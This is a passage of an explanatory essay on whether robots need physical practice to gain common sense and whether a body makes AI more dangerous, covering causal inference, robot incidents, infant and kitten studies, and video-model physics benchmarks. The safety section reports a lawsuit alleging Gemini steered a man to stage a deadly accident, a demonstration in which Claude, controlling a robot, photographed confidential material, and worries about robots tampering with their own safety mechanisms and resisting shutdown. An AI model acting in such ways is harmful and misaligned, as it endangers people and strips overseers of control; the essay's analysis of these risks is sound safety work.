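Planning requires knowledge of causes. In a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun describes using a causal world model to work out which interventions would give a chemical compound a desired property. But Dupoux and colleagues accept that systems that learn only by observation struggle to tell causation from correlation.

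Suppose a model learns from 1,000 videos of people carrying mugs of tea. The mugs are opaque, so the camera doesn't show how full they are. People carry 500 mugs with two hands and spill 200 of them. They carry the other 500 with one hand and spill 50.

One explanation is that using two hands causes spills, perhaps because it makes people walk awkwardly. Another is that a hidden factor, such as how full the mug is, causes both. Suppose half of the 1,000 mugs are full, and people use two hands for 80% of the full mugs and 20% of the others. Half the full mugs spill however people hold them, and mugs that aren't full never spill. The two-handed group then has 400 full mugs and 200 spills, and the one-handed group has 100 full mugs and 50 spills. These numbers match the videos. A million more videos of the same kind would show the same percentages, so they wouldn't help us tell which explanation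 is right.

An intervention would separate the effect of using two hands from the effect of how full the mug is. Suppose someone tosses a coin before lifting each mug and uses two hands on heads and one on tails. How full the mug is doesn't affect the coin, so each group will contain about 250 full mugs.

| Grip | Spills when people choose the grip | Spills with a coin toss, if two hands cause spills | Spills with a coin toss, if fullness is the hidden cause |
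|---|---|---|---|
| Two hands | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| One hand | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |

Statisticians write $do(A)$ for setting A from outside instead of merely observing it. If fullness is the hidden cause, then

$$P(\text{spill} \mid \text{two hands}) = 0.4$$

$$P(\text{spill} \mid do(\text{two hands})) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.25$$

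A robot that wrongly inferred that the grip caused the spills would carry every mug in one hand and predict that it would spill 10% of them. It would actually spill 25%, the same overall rate as the people in the videos.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Defenders of learning without a body can reply that the learner needs the results of an intervention but doesn't have to carry it out. A video of someone else tossing the coin would settle the question about the mugs just as well. Doctors learn which drugs work by reading about trials that other people ran. Text and video also record many informal experiments, in which cooks swap ingredients, mechanics replace one part at a time, and toddlers tip cups over to see what happens. Sometimes a writer states the hidden cause, such as having spilled their tea because they had overfilled the mug.

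This is a good reply, but the misleading videos also showed other people's actions. They misled because people chose their grip based on how full the mug was, which also affected whether the tea spilled. Someone else's choice of grip is as informative as one made by coin toss only if the reason for it has no separate effect on the result, and a viewer often can't tell whether it does. A robot can choose its grip by coin toss, and it would have to do this or vary its grip in some similar way, because if it always used two hands for heavy mugs, its own data would show the same misleading pattern.

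The reply fails when nobody has recorded the relevant information. A video shows fingers around a wet glass but not how hard they squeeze, and hardly anyone writes that down. A viewer can infer a little from whitened fingertips or a slipping glass. Better instruments could record some of the touch and force that video misses, and a model could learn from those recordings without having a body.

But recordings of human hands would not show exactly what happens when a particular robot closes a gripper with worn rubber pads. Dupoux and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the retargeting problem, in which a learner has to translate what another body did into its own movements. Roboticists often avoid this problem by operating the robot remotely, so that the data comes from its own body. Children don't learn to walk just by copying adults either. They roll and crawl first, and find out through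 trial and error what their own bodies can do.

### Knowing that and knowing how

The case for learning common sense without a body is mainly about knowing that something is so, which differs from knowing how to do it. Someone can know that a bicycle stays up if the rider steers towards the side it is falling to, and still fall off. Chalmers says that a language model without a body has at best a kind of knowing-that and lacks embodied know-how. He does not think the gap is huge, because engineers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt text-trained models to control a body. But they still had to train the models further, so this suggests that reading can shorten practice but not that it can replace it.

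Hazard knowledge and social common sense are mostly knowledge of facts (knowing-that), as with the upturned knife and the half-eaten meal. Physical common sense includes both facts, such as that a full glass spills when it tilts, and skills, such as carrying the glass level. In a robot with two models, the embodied reasoning model would need most of the facts and the VLA most of the skills.

The case for learning without a body is therefore strongest for knowledge that would be most dangerous to gain by trial and error. A robot could learn from text that knives go in the dishwasher basket point down. It would still have to practise turning a knife over without dropping it, but it could start with a blunt one.

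## The case that a body makes AI more dangerous

Some safety researchers argue that a robot is more dangerous than the same model without a body, however it got its common sense, because it handles physical objects. A robot that learned from text which way up a knife goes in the dishwasher still has to pick up the knife. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, calls a body an amplifier of AI risk.

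The institute, a new nonprofit, worries less about clumsiness than about a robot that passes its tests and then does something harmful in a situation nobody thought to test. Current models for controlling robots fail at about 10% to 20% of tasks in controlled tests, but the institute expects companies to fix such frequent failures because nobody would buy the robots otherwise.

Like Alt and colleagues, the institute thinks physical experience might lead to more general intelligence, which could make a robot better at pursuing a harmful goal.

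### Force, and harm that nobody can undo

An AI without a body usually needs a person to do anything physical for it. The institute cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's chatbot Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage an accident that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. If the model had controlled a capable robot, it would not have needed him. But the institute knows of no evidence that chatbots pursue such goals without a long conversation first, and it accepts that today's best models could more easily persuade a person than control a robot well enough to do the same job.

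Some robots are already strong enough to do serious damage. According to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026), the Chinese company Unitree released a video in October of its H2-X humanoid, which can kick in a car door and lift the front of a vehicle. Limits on force and speed make blows less harmful, but Alt and colleagues point out that a robot can also cause harm without hitting anyone, for instance by handing a knife to a toddler. In *Embodied AI* (2025), Perlo, Robey and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't predict that the glass may fall and break.

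When a chatbot starts giving bad answers, its developer can go back to an earlier version. A robot's developer can do that too, but it won't repair anything the robot has broken. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat recovering from failures as a separate requirement from withstanding faults, and recommend that a person approve irreversible or high-force actions before the robot takes them.

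The difference in risk between robots and software is partly one of degree. Software can also make irreversible mistakes, such as leaking a secret, and a robot can easily move a misplaced plate back. But a robot can injure people directly, and it often has very little time to correct a mistake. A glass that slides off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

### Robots in people's homes

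Developers of the most capable chatbots run them on their own servers, which helps them block dangerous uses. A robot can't wait for a distant server to catch its balance, and it must keep working when the connection drops, so some of its software must run on board. The institute expects this to make robots easier to hack and to retrain in ways that remove their safeguards.

Robots may also be harder to stop. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet could require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They add that a robot able to reach its own hardware might tamper with the safety mechanisms there. A developer could keep every robot connected, but the connection would give attackers a way in and could leak private data.

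The problem is less serious if only the fast controllers run on the robot. An embodied reasoning model that plans one step every few seconds could stay on a server, where the developer can monitor and withdraw it. The robot would then need a safe way to stop whenever it lost contact with the server, which is harder if it is carrying something dangerous, such as a pan of hot oil.

A robot that clears tables also needs cameras. Perlo and colleagues note that because a robot carries its sensors around, it can learn far more about the people it lives with than a fixed security camera can. The institute cites a demonstration by Sharrock and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave it to the user who had asked for it. The institute says the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. One demonstration can't show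 how often this would happen, but it suggests that safety training for conversation may not carry over when the model controls a robot with a camera.

The institute also expects people to trust and depend on robots more than they should, especially expressive ones. Its evidence for this is weaker because it partly extrapolates from concerns about people's attachment to chatbots. But the danger is plausible, because people may judge a robot's common sense by its manners. A guest who hears a humanoid politely offer to take the plates may assume, as they would not with a dishwasher, that it knows to leave an absent diner's meal alone.

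### How a fault reaches the motors

Feng and colleagues divide an embodied AI system into four layers and argue that a fault in one usually spreads to others. The bottom layer contains the sensors, motors and power supply. The second contains the operating system and the software that passes messages between parts. The third handles perception, planning and control, and includes VLAs. The top layer is the remote infrastructure that trains models and sends out updates.

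The table-clearing robot could hurt someone this way even if each part seemed to work. Suppose its computer is overloaded and its camera images arrive 0.2 seconds late. A diner reaches towards her glass at 1 metre per second, so her hand is 20 centimetres ahead of where the latest image shows it. The vision model correctly locates the hand in the old image. The planner chooses a path for the gripper that passes 15 centimetres in front of that position, and the motors follow the path exactly. The gripper can then hit her hand.

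Feng and colleagues describe this kind of failure as acting on a coherent but false picture of the world. Testing the vision model or the motors separately wouldn't reveal it, but checking the age of each image would. Glare, fog and a badly calibrated camera can also give the robot a false picture, and a corrupted update can change its behaviour directly. Attackers can exploit many of the same weaknesses, for instance by shining a laser at a sensor, sending false commands to the motors, or slipping bad examples into the training data.

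*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, concludes that each new capability brings new weaknesses. A door lock that recognises faces can misidentify someone. A museum guide robot can also misunderstand what visitors say, a self-driving car can plan a bad route, and a humanoid can injure someone with its hands. Errors in perception can affect every later stage, including planning and action.

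But a robot with more ways to fail won't necessarily do more harm. Better perception also helps it notice the diner's hand in time. And Li and colleagues mainly cover attacks and defences that researchers have devised, which show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

Researchers have also studied some of these dangers much more than others. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of them on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity, standards or social effects. The institute estimates that companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build general-purpose models for robots, and that dedicated funding for the models' safety is close to zero. The institute is seeking donations for such safety work, so it has an interest in stressing the gap.

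### Does a body confine an AI?

However, the online essay *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI* suggests that a body makes AI safer by keeping a mind's experience and power within limits that people can understand and manage. Someone who wants to move a cup has to send signals to their muscles and overcome the cup's inertia. An intelligence spread across a network might have no such delay between deciding and acting, and no single location.

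The essay is a thought experiment, but its description fits robots quite well. A robot arm can only break what it can reach, and people can see it coming and can often step back or press a stop button. It learns slowly from physical practice because it can't speed up a falling glass. It is also harder to copy than a program, because someone has to build each robot, while anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a program. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports a Counterpoint Research estimate that manufacturers shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026.

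However, these limits apply to the body, not the model that controls it, and one model can control many bodies. HumanoidMegaHub also reports that Amazon runs a single model on 500 robots. Sharing a model need not increase the average harm, but it can make the harm happen all at once.

Suppose each trained model has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes a robot drop whatever it is holding when the lights go out. If 1,000 robots each have a separately trained model, and the flaws are independent, about 10 robots will have the flaw, and almost certainly no more than 25. If all 1,000 share one model, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number is 10 in both cases, but only the shared model could make all 1,000 robots drop things in the same power cut. But an engineer who found the shared flaw could correct it in every robot with one update.

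A body does even less to confine an AI that can also act online. The humanoid that Huh and colleagues built uses general-purpose models, which can also work with software. Connecting such a model to a robot adds a way to act and leaves the others in place. To confine the AI, engineers would have to cut the robot off from the network, but the developer could then no longer monitor, update or stop it remotely.

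So the confinement argument works best for an isolated robot with a narrow job, such as a factory arm. It gives us a reason to prefer that robot to an equally capable AI that can act anywhere on the internet, but no reason to think that attaching an online AI to a robot would make the AI safer.

### Injuries and near misses in 2025 and 2026

Accidents are evidence of the dangers of physical AI only if the AI contributed to them. If a bolt breaks and a robot arm falls on someone, the arm would probably have fallen whatever software controlled it. The most relevant accidents are those in which learned behaviour produced the harmful movement.

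Robotaxi crashes are well documented because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators to report them. Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas. By the end of March 2026, its cars had travelled 220.6 million miles without a human driver. The crash counts below are approximate and are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

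| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 3 | 50 |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 156 | 863 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 66 | 371 |

Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but even nine would be far below 50. Waymo did this analysis itself, using public crash reports so that others could check it. It acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. For example, it couldn't fully adjust for the time of day, and people crash more often late at night. But people fail to report many of their crashes. Waymo corrects for this only in its figures for any reported injury, so the other two rows may understate its advantage.

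These figures don't refute the institute, because it is comparing AI with a body to AI without one. An AI with a body can run people over, even though Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance. The figures are also weak evidence about household robots. Alt and colleagues note that safety for self-driving cars centres on avoiding collisions, whereas most physical tasks require contact. A robot clearing a table, for example, has to touch the plates.

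Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and several recent ones had little to do with how its cars behaved. *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*, from the robot incident register The Machine Record, describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 in which an oncoming vehicle hit a stopped robotaxi at speed and pushed it into another. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. The register also reproduces two of Waymo's reports to NHTSA. In *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a speeding SUV hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light in Scottsdale in June. In *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*, an SUV hit a robotaxi from behind as it slowed for a stop sign in Las Vegas in July. Both SUV drivers were seriously injured.

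Waymo's trouble with school buses is more relevant. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, its cars drove past school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had fully installed the fix by 17 November. Its recall filing mentioned no collisions. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, and said most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) also reports the inquiry.

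Waymo responded with new software, so the cause was probably bad decisions rather than broken parts. We can't tell from this whether the decisions came from a learned policy or from rules that engineers wrote. But the case shows how a shared fault can affect a whole fleet, and how one inadequate update can leave it in every car. As with the knife left point-up in the dishwasher, a car would learn little about this danger from trial and error alone, because passing a stopped bus usually just saves time.

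In another case, a robotaxi hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, apparently a repost of an article from The Verge, reports that the car had been travelling at about 17 miles per hour and that, according to Waymo, it had slowed to about 6 when it hit the child. The child reported minor injuries. At that speed the car had about an eighth of its original kinetic energy, so braking probably prevented a much worse injury. Whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school is a question about its judgement. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the crash.

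The evidence on industrial robots is harder to interpret. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. Learned behaviour could have caused the increase, but so could a faster pace of work or more people working close to machines. An investigator would need to know what was controlling the robot when each injury happened. Most industrial robots still repeat one job, so many of their accidents will be ordinary machine accidents.

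Humanoids have also hurt people. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was working as intended. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, says that the kick happened by accident during a martial-arts show in China and that the incident ended well. If the engineers were right, the robot kicked as it was supposed to, but neither the robot nor the organisers made sure that nobody was in the way. That shows that a strong machine is dangerous near people, but it doesn't show that learning went wrong.

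In September, Filankembo's *Un robot devient fou et se déchaîne (encore) sur un humain* (2026) described a humanoid robot in China punching and kicking an engineer. A learned policy could cause this, but so could a faulty sensor or an operator's mistaken command.

Other humanoids have damaged themselves or lost control. Mullick (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* that a Unitree H1 veered off course at high speed in August and crashed. Global Times reported that the H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip the day after its launch. Learned behaviour may have contributed to both accidents, but a worn joint or a slippery floor can also make a robot fall.

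A handful of incidents among more than 38,000 new humanoids is weak evidence of safety, because news reports favour dramatic videos and can miss minor injuries, and some of the robots may hardly have been used. To work out an injury rate, researchers would need to know how many hours humanoids spend near people and how many people they hurt, which would take the kind of reporting that NHTSA requires for robotaxis.

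## Does acting teach common sense that reading and watching do not?

Letting a robot learn by trial and error is worth the danger only if acting teaches it something it couldn't learn more safely from text, images or video. To test this, a researcher would ideally give two learners the same information and let only one act. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tried this with kittens in 1963.

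### Active and passive kittens

Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in a lit carousel in pairs for three hours a day. They harnessed each pair to opposite ends of a horizontal arm. One kitten walked and turned the arm while the other rode on a platform, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with an apparent drop under one side. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that the walkers could tell the drop from the shallow side, while the riders showed no sign of doing so. *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* adds that the riders were also abnormal at placing their paws by sight and at judging distance.

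In a later experiment, Held's group let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kitten then coped with the cliff using its walking eye but failed using its riding eye. So the riders in the earlier experiment didn't fail just because they were too timid to move around.

But other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result, and one group suspected that the riders had paid less attention to their surroundings. The group gave some riders toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. These kittens learned to recognise the drop even though they couldn't walk around. Kittens that saw as much light but had nothing to hold their attention didn't learn to. The experiment with separate eyes doesn't rule this explanation out, because a kitten could have lost interest on every ride. If attention was the problem, we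 can learn little about AI from the carousel, since a model processes all the video it is given in training.

Held's team also fitted adults with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around in the prisms learned to correct for the shift, but people who moved around in a wheelchair didn't, even when they controlled the chair themselves. The team concluded that people have to practise the specific movement they are relearning, although later studies found some adjustment with passive movement or no movement at all.

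A robot faces a similar problem when someone knocks its camera slightly out of line. It can move its gripper around and learn where the gripper now appears in the image, but an engineer could also measure the camera's new angle and type it in. Acting is often the easiest way to get this information, but it isn't the only way.

### What infants learn from falling

Infants get far more physical practice than the kittens in the carousel experiment did. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months at play and found that they averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, six hours of play would include about 14,000 steps and 100 falls.

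Infants learn surprisingly specific lessons from practicing crawling and walking. In *Learning in the Development of Infant Locomotion* (1997), Karen Adolph followed infants from their first weeks of crawling until they could walk, and tested them on slopes with an adult ready to catch them. New crawlers plunged down slopes that were much too steep. After weeks of crawling, they judged well which slopes they could manage. But when they started to walk, they went straight over the edge of slopes they had learned to avoid as crawlers.

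Adolph found the same thing with gaps in *Specificity of Learning* (2000). She offered nine-month-olds a toy on the far side of an adjustable gap. When they were sitting, which they had practised for longer, they refused to lean across gaps that were too wide. When they were crawling, the same infants tried to cross gaps that were too wide and fell in.

The infants seem to have learned how far they could lean or tilt in one posture without losing their balance. That is useful physical common sense, but it isn't general knowledge that drops are dangerous, which would have made them careful in both postures. A robot that learned caution in the same way might need to relearn it after every change of gripper. Robots may not learn this way, though, because a model, unlike an infant, can train on several bodies at once.

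Falls may teach infants less than the story of the child and the hot stove suggests. In *The impact of errors in infant development* (2021), Han and Adolph studied videos of 563 falls by 138 infants. The infants fussed after only 4% of the falls, were playing again within seconds, and went back to the objects and raised surfaces involved. Han and Adolph suggest that shrugging off errors helps infants keep practising until they can walk well. This works because the falls are mild and adults keep infants away from the stairs.

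### What people born blind know about seeing

Studies of people born blind show how much someone can learn about a sense they have never had. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe a young blind girl, Kelli. When someone told her to look up, she reached upwards, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads. But she understood that other people see differently. When asked to let her mother see something, she held it out and didn't expect her mother to touch it.

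Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 adults born blind to sort animals by appearance. They largely agreed with sighted people about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do well on colour, because sighted people find it easiest to describe. Their mistakes suggest that they often inferred an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat.

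In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to name yellow as the colour of a banana. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars, and the blind people could explain why. They lacked some arbitrary facts about colour but understood how colours come about and what they are for.

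A model that learned only from text might have a similar mixture of knowledge. It could know why oil makes a plate slippery but be quite wrong about how slippery it is. The comparison is limited, though, because blind people have spent their lives touching things, moving around and talking to others. They show that people can do without one sense, but a text-only model lacks much more than that.

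### One child's video diary

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much an AI could learn from a child's experience without acting itself. A boy wore a head camera for a few hours each month between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the video, about 1% of the time he was awake, to train a model to match video frames with the words people were saying at that moment.

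The model then had to match a word, such as "ball", to one of four pictures. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On pictures of objects from outside the boy's home, it scored about 35%. So watching and listening to a small amount of ordinary video is enough to link some words to how things look.

But the boy decided where the camera pointed. He picked things up, turned them over and walked towards whatever interested him, often while a parent talked about it. Like the kitten on the platform, the model had a partner who did the exploring. The test covered only the names of things, so we can't tell whether the model also learned that balls roll.

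### Impossible events on video

Psychologists often test what infants know about objects by showing them something impossible and seeing whether they look at it for longer. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar test for AI. Each scene has four computer-generated videos, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path. In the possible videos, the ball hits a brick and changes direction, or rolls on if there is no brick. The impossible videos swap these endings, so a model can't do well just by preferring one kind of motion.

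V-JEPA 2, a video model based on LeCun's approach, performed best in 2025. The researchers measured its prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what came next, and checked whether the error was larger for impossible events. An earlier V-JEPA had scored 98% on a simpler version of the test but only 54% on this one.

Researchers used the test again in 2026 with other methods. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, asked four open models that handle video and text whether each event was possible, and then gave them worked examples from other videos. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained a simple classifier to read the answer from V-JEPA 2's internal states. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) and Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive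 Physics?*, did the same with a range of video models.

| Who or what judged the videos | Source | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Bordes and colleagues | 96.4% | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2, by its surprise | Bordes and colleagues | 57.5% | 50% |
| Four open models, asked directly | Wang and colleagues | 48–50% | 50% |
| The best of these with worked examples | Wang and colleagues | 54% | 50% |
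| Classifier on V-JEPA 2 | Hristov and colleagues | 57.9% | 50% |
| Classifiers on several video models | *The Invisible Hand of Physics* | about 55–68% | 50% |
| Best classifier, scored by whole scenes | Punzo and colleagues | 73.9% | 17% |

The last row uses a stricter measure. A scene counts as correct only if the classifier ranks both possible videos above both impossible ones, which a random ranking would do one time in six. This makes 73.9% the most impressive result by an AI in the table. But the classifiers had learned from labelled examples of this kind of video. Their success means that video models contain some information about what is possible, though a model may not use it.

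Hristov and colleagues made videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the sphere either stopped or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average when the sphere stopped, even when there was a platform to stop it. Its error depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether the movement was physically plausible.

### When a few millimetres matter

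A few millimetres can determine whether a glass near the edge of a table falls. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 300 pairs of pictures that differed only in one small detail, which changed what should happen next. Eleven video models had to generate the rest of the scene from each picture. A model passed only if it got both pictures in a pair right, and a model that guessed would pass 25% of the time.

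The best model passed 18.3%. The models did worse than guessing because they usually generated the same outcome for both pictures. Two models built for robotics passed only 8.0% and 6.3%, and a large model built for physical AI did about as well as a general one. When Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome in the prompt, the best model passed 73.7%, so it could often generate the correct outcome but usually couldn't predict it.

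On Luo and colleagues' pictures, the video models changed their answers about equally often whether a small shift changed the outcome or an equal shift made no difference. This is a problem for the idea that a model will learn physical common sense just by predicting enough video. LeCun would blame predicting every pixel, but V-JEPA 2, which avoids that, didn't do well at spotting impossible events either. The models that did best on the pictures were vision-language models, which learn from text as well as images and could answer in words. One of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, changed its answer in 61% of cases where the shift changed the outcome, and in only 15% where it didn't.

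Language can also mislead a model about what it sees. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a video of a ball rolling past a row of dominoes without touching them. The dominoes stayed up, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, described the ball knocking them down. On 168 matched pairs of videos showing expected and unexpected events, GPT-4o judged both videos correctly only 31% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33%. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that models asked for physical quantities also relied more on remembered facts than on the video.

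A robot with this habit might pour water into a full glass because glasses on a tray are usually empty. Physical practice could help by penalising the mistake. But Zhao and colleagues improved two models considerably without physical practice, by training them on matched videos and making them describe what they saw before giving a verdict. One model's score rose from 13% of pairs to 46%.

### Training the same model with and without practice

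The evidence so far comes from comparing models that differ in size and training data as well as in what they have watched or done. Training a single model in two ways gives a fairer comparison.

In an early attempt, *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) had a program do chores and explore at random in a simulated household, then trained language models on written descriptions of what happened. This raised the models' scores on 18 tests by an average of 64%, and small models matched or beat ChatGPT on some of them. But the language models only read about the actions. Many of the tests also concerned household activities, so the models may have gained from extra text on the subject rather than from anything specific to acting.

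Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, made a more direct comparison. They showed a small vision-language model pictures of simulated block towers. In one task, the model had to say how far to move a badly placed top block. One copy learned by trial and error, giving 16 answers for each picture and receiving higher rewards for moves that made the tower stable and centred the block. Another copy learned from examples of the best answer.

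Both copies scored within a thousandth of a point of the maximum of 20 on this task. But when the researchers put the misplaced block on the floor beside the tower, which called for the same sideways judgement over a longer distance, both scored about zero. On photographs of real towers, copies trained to judge stability scored 60% after trial and error and 59% after learning from examples, which was slightly better than guessing but worse than people. Trial and error had one advantage in a further test on an older model. A copy that learned two tasks in turn by trial and error could still do both, whereas one that learned from examples lost much of its skill at the first. Mixing the examples for both tasks largely solved this problem.

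These results are evidence against the view that any kind of interaction will produce physical common sense, but weaker evidence against the view that having a body would. The model acted only by writing down a number, and in the main experiment it received a score without seeing the tower fall. Showing it pictures of the results of earlier moves didn't help it generalise either. But the model never had to carry out a long series of its own actions, as a child does when playing with blocks.

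### What robot training makes a model forget

Robot training can also remove common sense that a VLA learned from images and text. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), researchers trained a version of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, on robot data alone. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, not just forgotten what objects look like.

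Some researchers have avoided most of this loss. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), a model trained on robot recordings together with ordinary images and text kept most of its earlier abilities, while the loss was severe in a version trained without the images and text. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reserves 3.4% of its training data for general images and text for this reason. But in the *TwinBrainVLA* experiments, even an equal mixture of robot data and general data didn't prevent the loss, so the details of the training must matter. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes merging model parameters after training to restore lost abilities.

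What a model forgets may matter for safety. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares OpenVLA, a well-known robot model, with the vision-language model it came from. OpenVLA was much worse at recognising traffic signs, arrows, weather symbols and public information signs, but just as good with colours. The researchers suspect that it lost whatever the robot recordings didn't contain. Robots in those recordings often had to find a red block but rarely had to obey a sign. A home robot trained this way might become better at gripping a bottle of bleach but worse at understanding the symbol on its label.

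These models learned from recordings, but learning by trial and error could cause the same problem if it covered only a narrow set of tasks. The two-model design gives some protection because the embodied reasoning model can keep its general knowledge while the VLA specialises in movement.

### Gemini 4 Argon

The strongest evidence that an AI doesn't need physical practice comes from Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon. Rao reports that it scored 87% on ERQA, a test of embodied reasoning, ahead of every other leading model. ERQA has 400 multiple-choice questions about pictures, such as which way a robot's arm should move to reach something. When Google published the test in early 2025, its best model got about half right.

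In July 2026, Hansen and Xu reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's specialised robotics model led the ERQA comparison. Argon, a general-purpose model, overtook it within three months. Argon is newer, so its lead doesn't mean that the extra robotics training was useless. ERQA also doesn't test everything a robot needs to notice. When Google's model had to identify from video which fifth of a task a robot had reached, it was right for 57.4% of frames.

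Argon also did well on the pictures in which a few millimetres matter. Luo and colleagues found that it judged both pictures correctly in 87.3% of the realistic pairs, compared with 31.3% for the best video model. But in a series of simulated scenes, it was right only 38% of the time at the positions nearest the tipping point. When the researchers let it write code to measure the pictures, it got more than 99% of these scenes right. Adding a physics simulator changed almost none of its answers. Argon apparently had the physics right but had trouble judging distances by eye. A robot at the dinner table could often avoid this problem by putting the glass well away from the edge.

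Argon has also controlled a real robot arm without training for the task. Rao describes how it set a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. After each move, it used a new picture from a camera on the robot's wrist to choose the next one, so it could try again if it failed to grip the mug.

Engineers gave Argon a lot of help. Software marked the camera picture with a 2-centimetre grid, a line showing which way the object lay, and marks showing where the gripper would close. Argon chose from ready-made commands, such as grasping at a given position and angle or lowering an object until it touched something. It had to work out the order of the steps and where to put the gripper, but other software turned its commands into movements and detected contact. Small mistakes also matter little with a mug and a napkin, so the demonstration doesn't show how Argon would do with a full glass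 of water.

Google describes Argon as a general-purpose model, which doesn't tell us what it was trained on. Its training data could have included recordings from robots, and it could have practised in simulators, so we can't treat it as a clear example of a model trained only on text and images. But even robot recordings would only have shown it what other machines had done.

Argon is good evidence against the claim that a model must practise with its own body before it can reason sensibly about objects. It isn't evidence against Tan and Jaiswal's point that somebody needed a body to gain that knowledge originally, and it doesn't show whether the same model would have done better after a year of handling crockery.

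### Physical, hazard and social common sense

For physical common sense, the answer depends on whether the robot needs a fact or a skill. Argon's results are strong evidence that a model can learn that an overhanging glass will fall without acting. Acting helps more clearly with matching movements to a particular body, as the infants did on slopes, though engineers can do some of this matching for a robot with measurements and ready-made commands. None of the AI experiments measured how much real practice with weight, grip and friction adds to what a strong model already knows, so acting may teach more than they suggest.

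The case for acting is much weaker for hazard knowledge. Despite their many falls, infants have to learn about the same slopes again when they start to walk. A robot can get most hazard knowledge from text instead, but it would have to keep that knowledge through robot training. OpenVLA's trouble with signs suggests developers can't assume it will.

Social common sense is the hardest to judge, because none of these experiments tested whether a robot learns what people want by acting among them. Kelli, who had never seen anything, understood a good deal about what her mother could see, which suggests that conversation can teach much of what we need to know about other people. A robot would still have to learn a household's habits from the people who live there, but it can ask them, for example before throwing away a half-eaten dinner.

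## Can a robot explore without causing harm?

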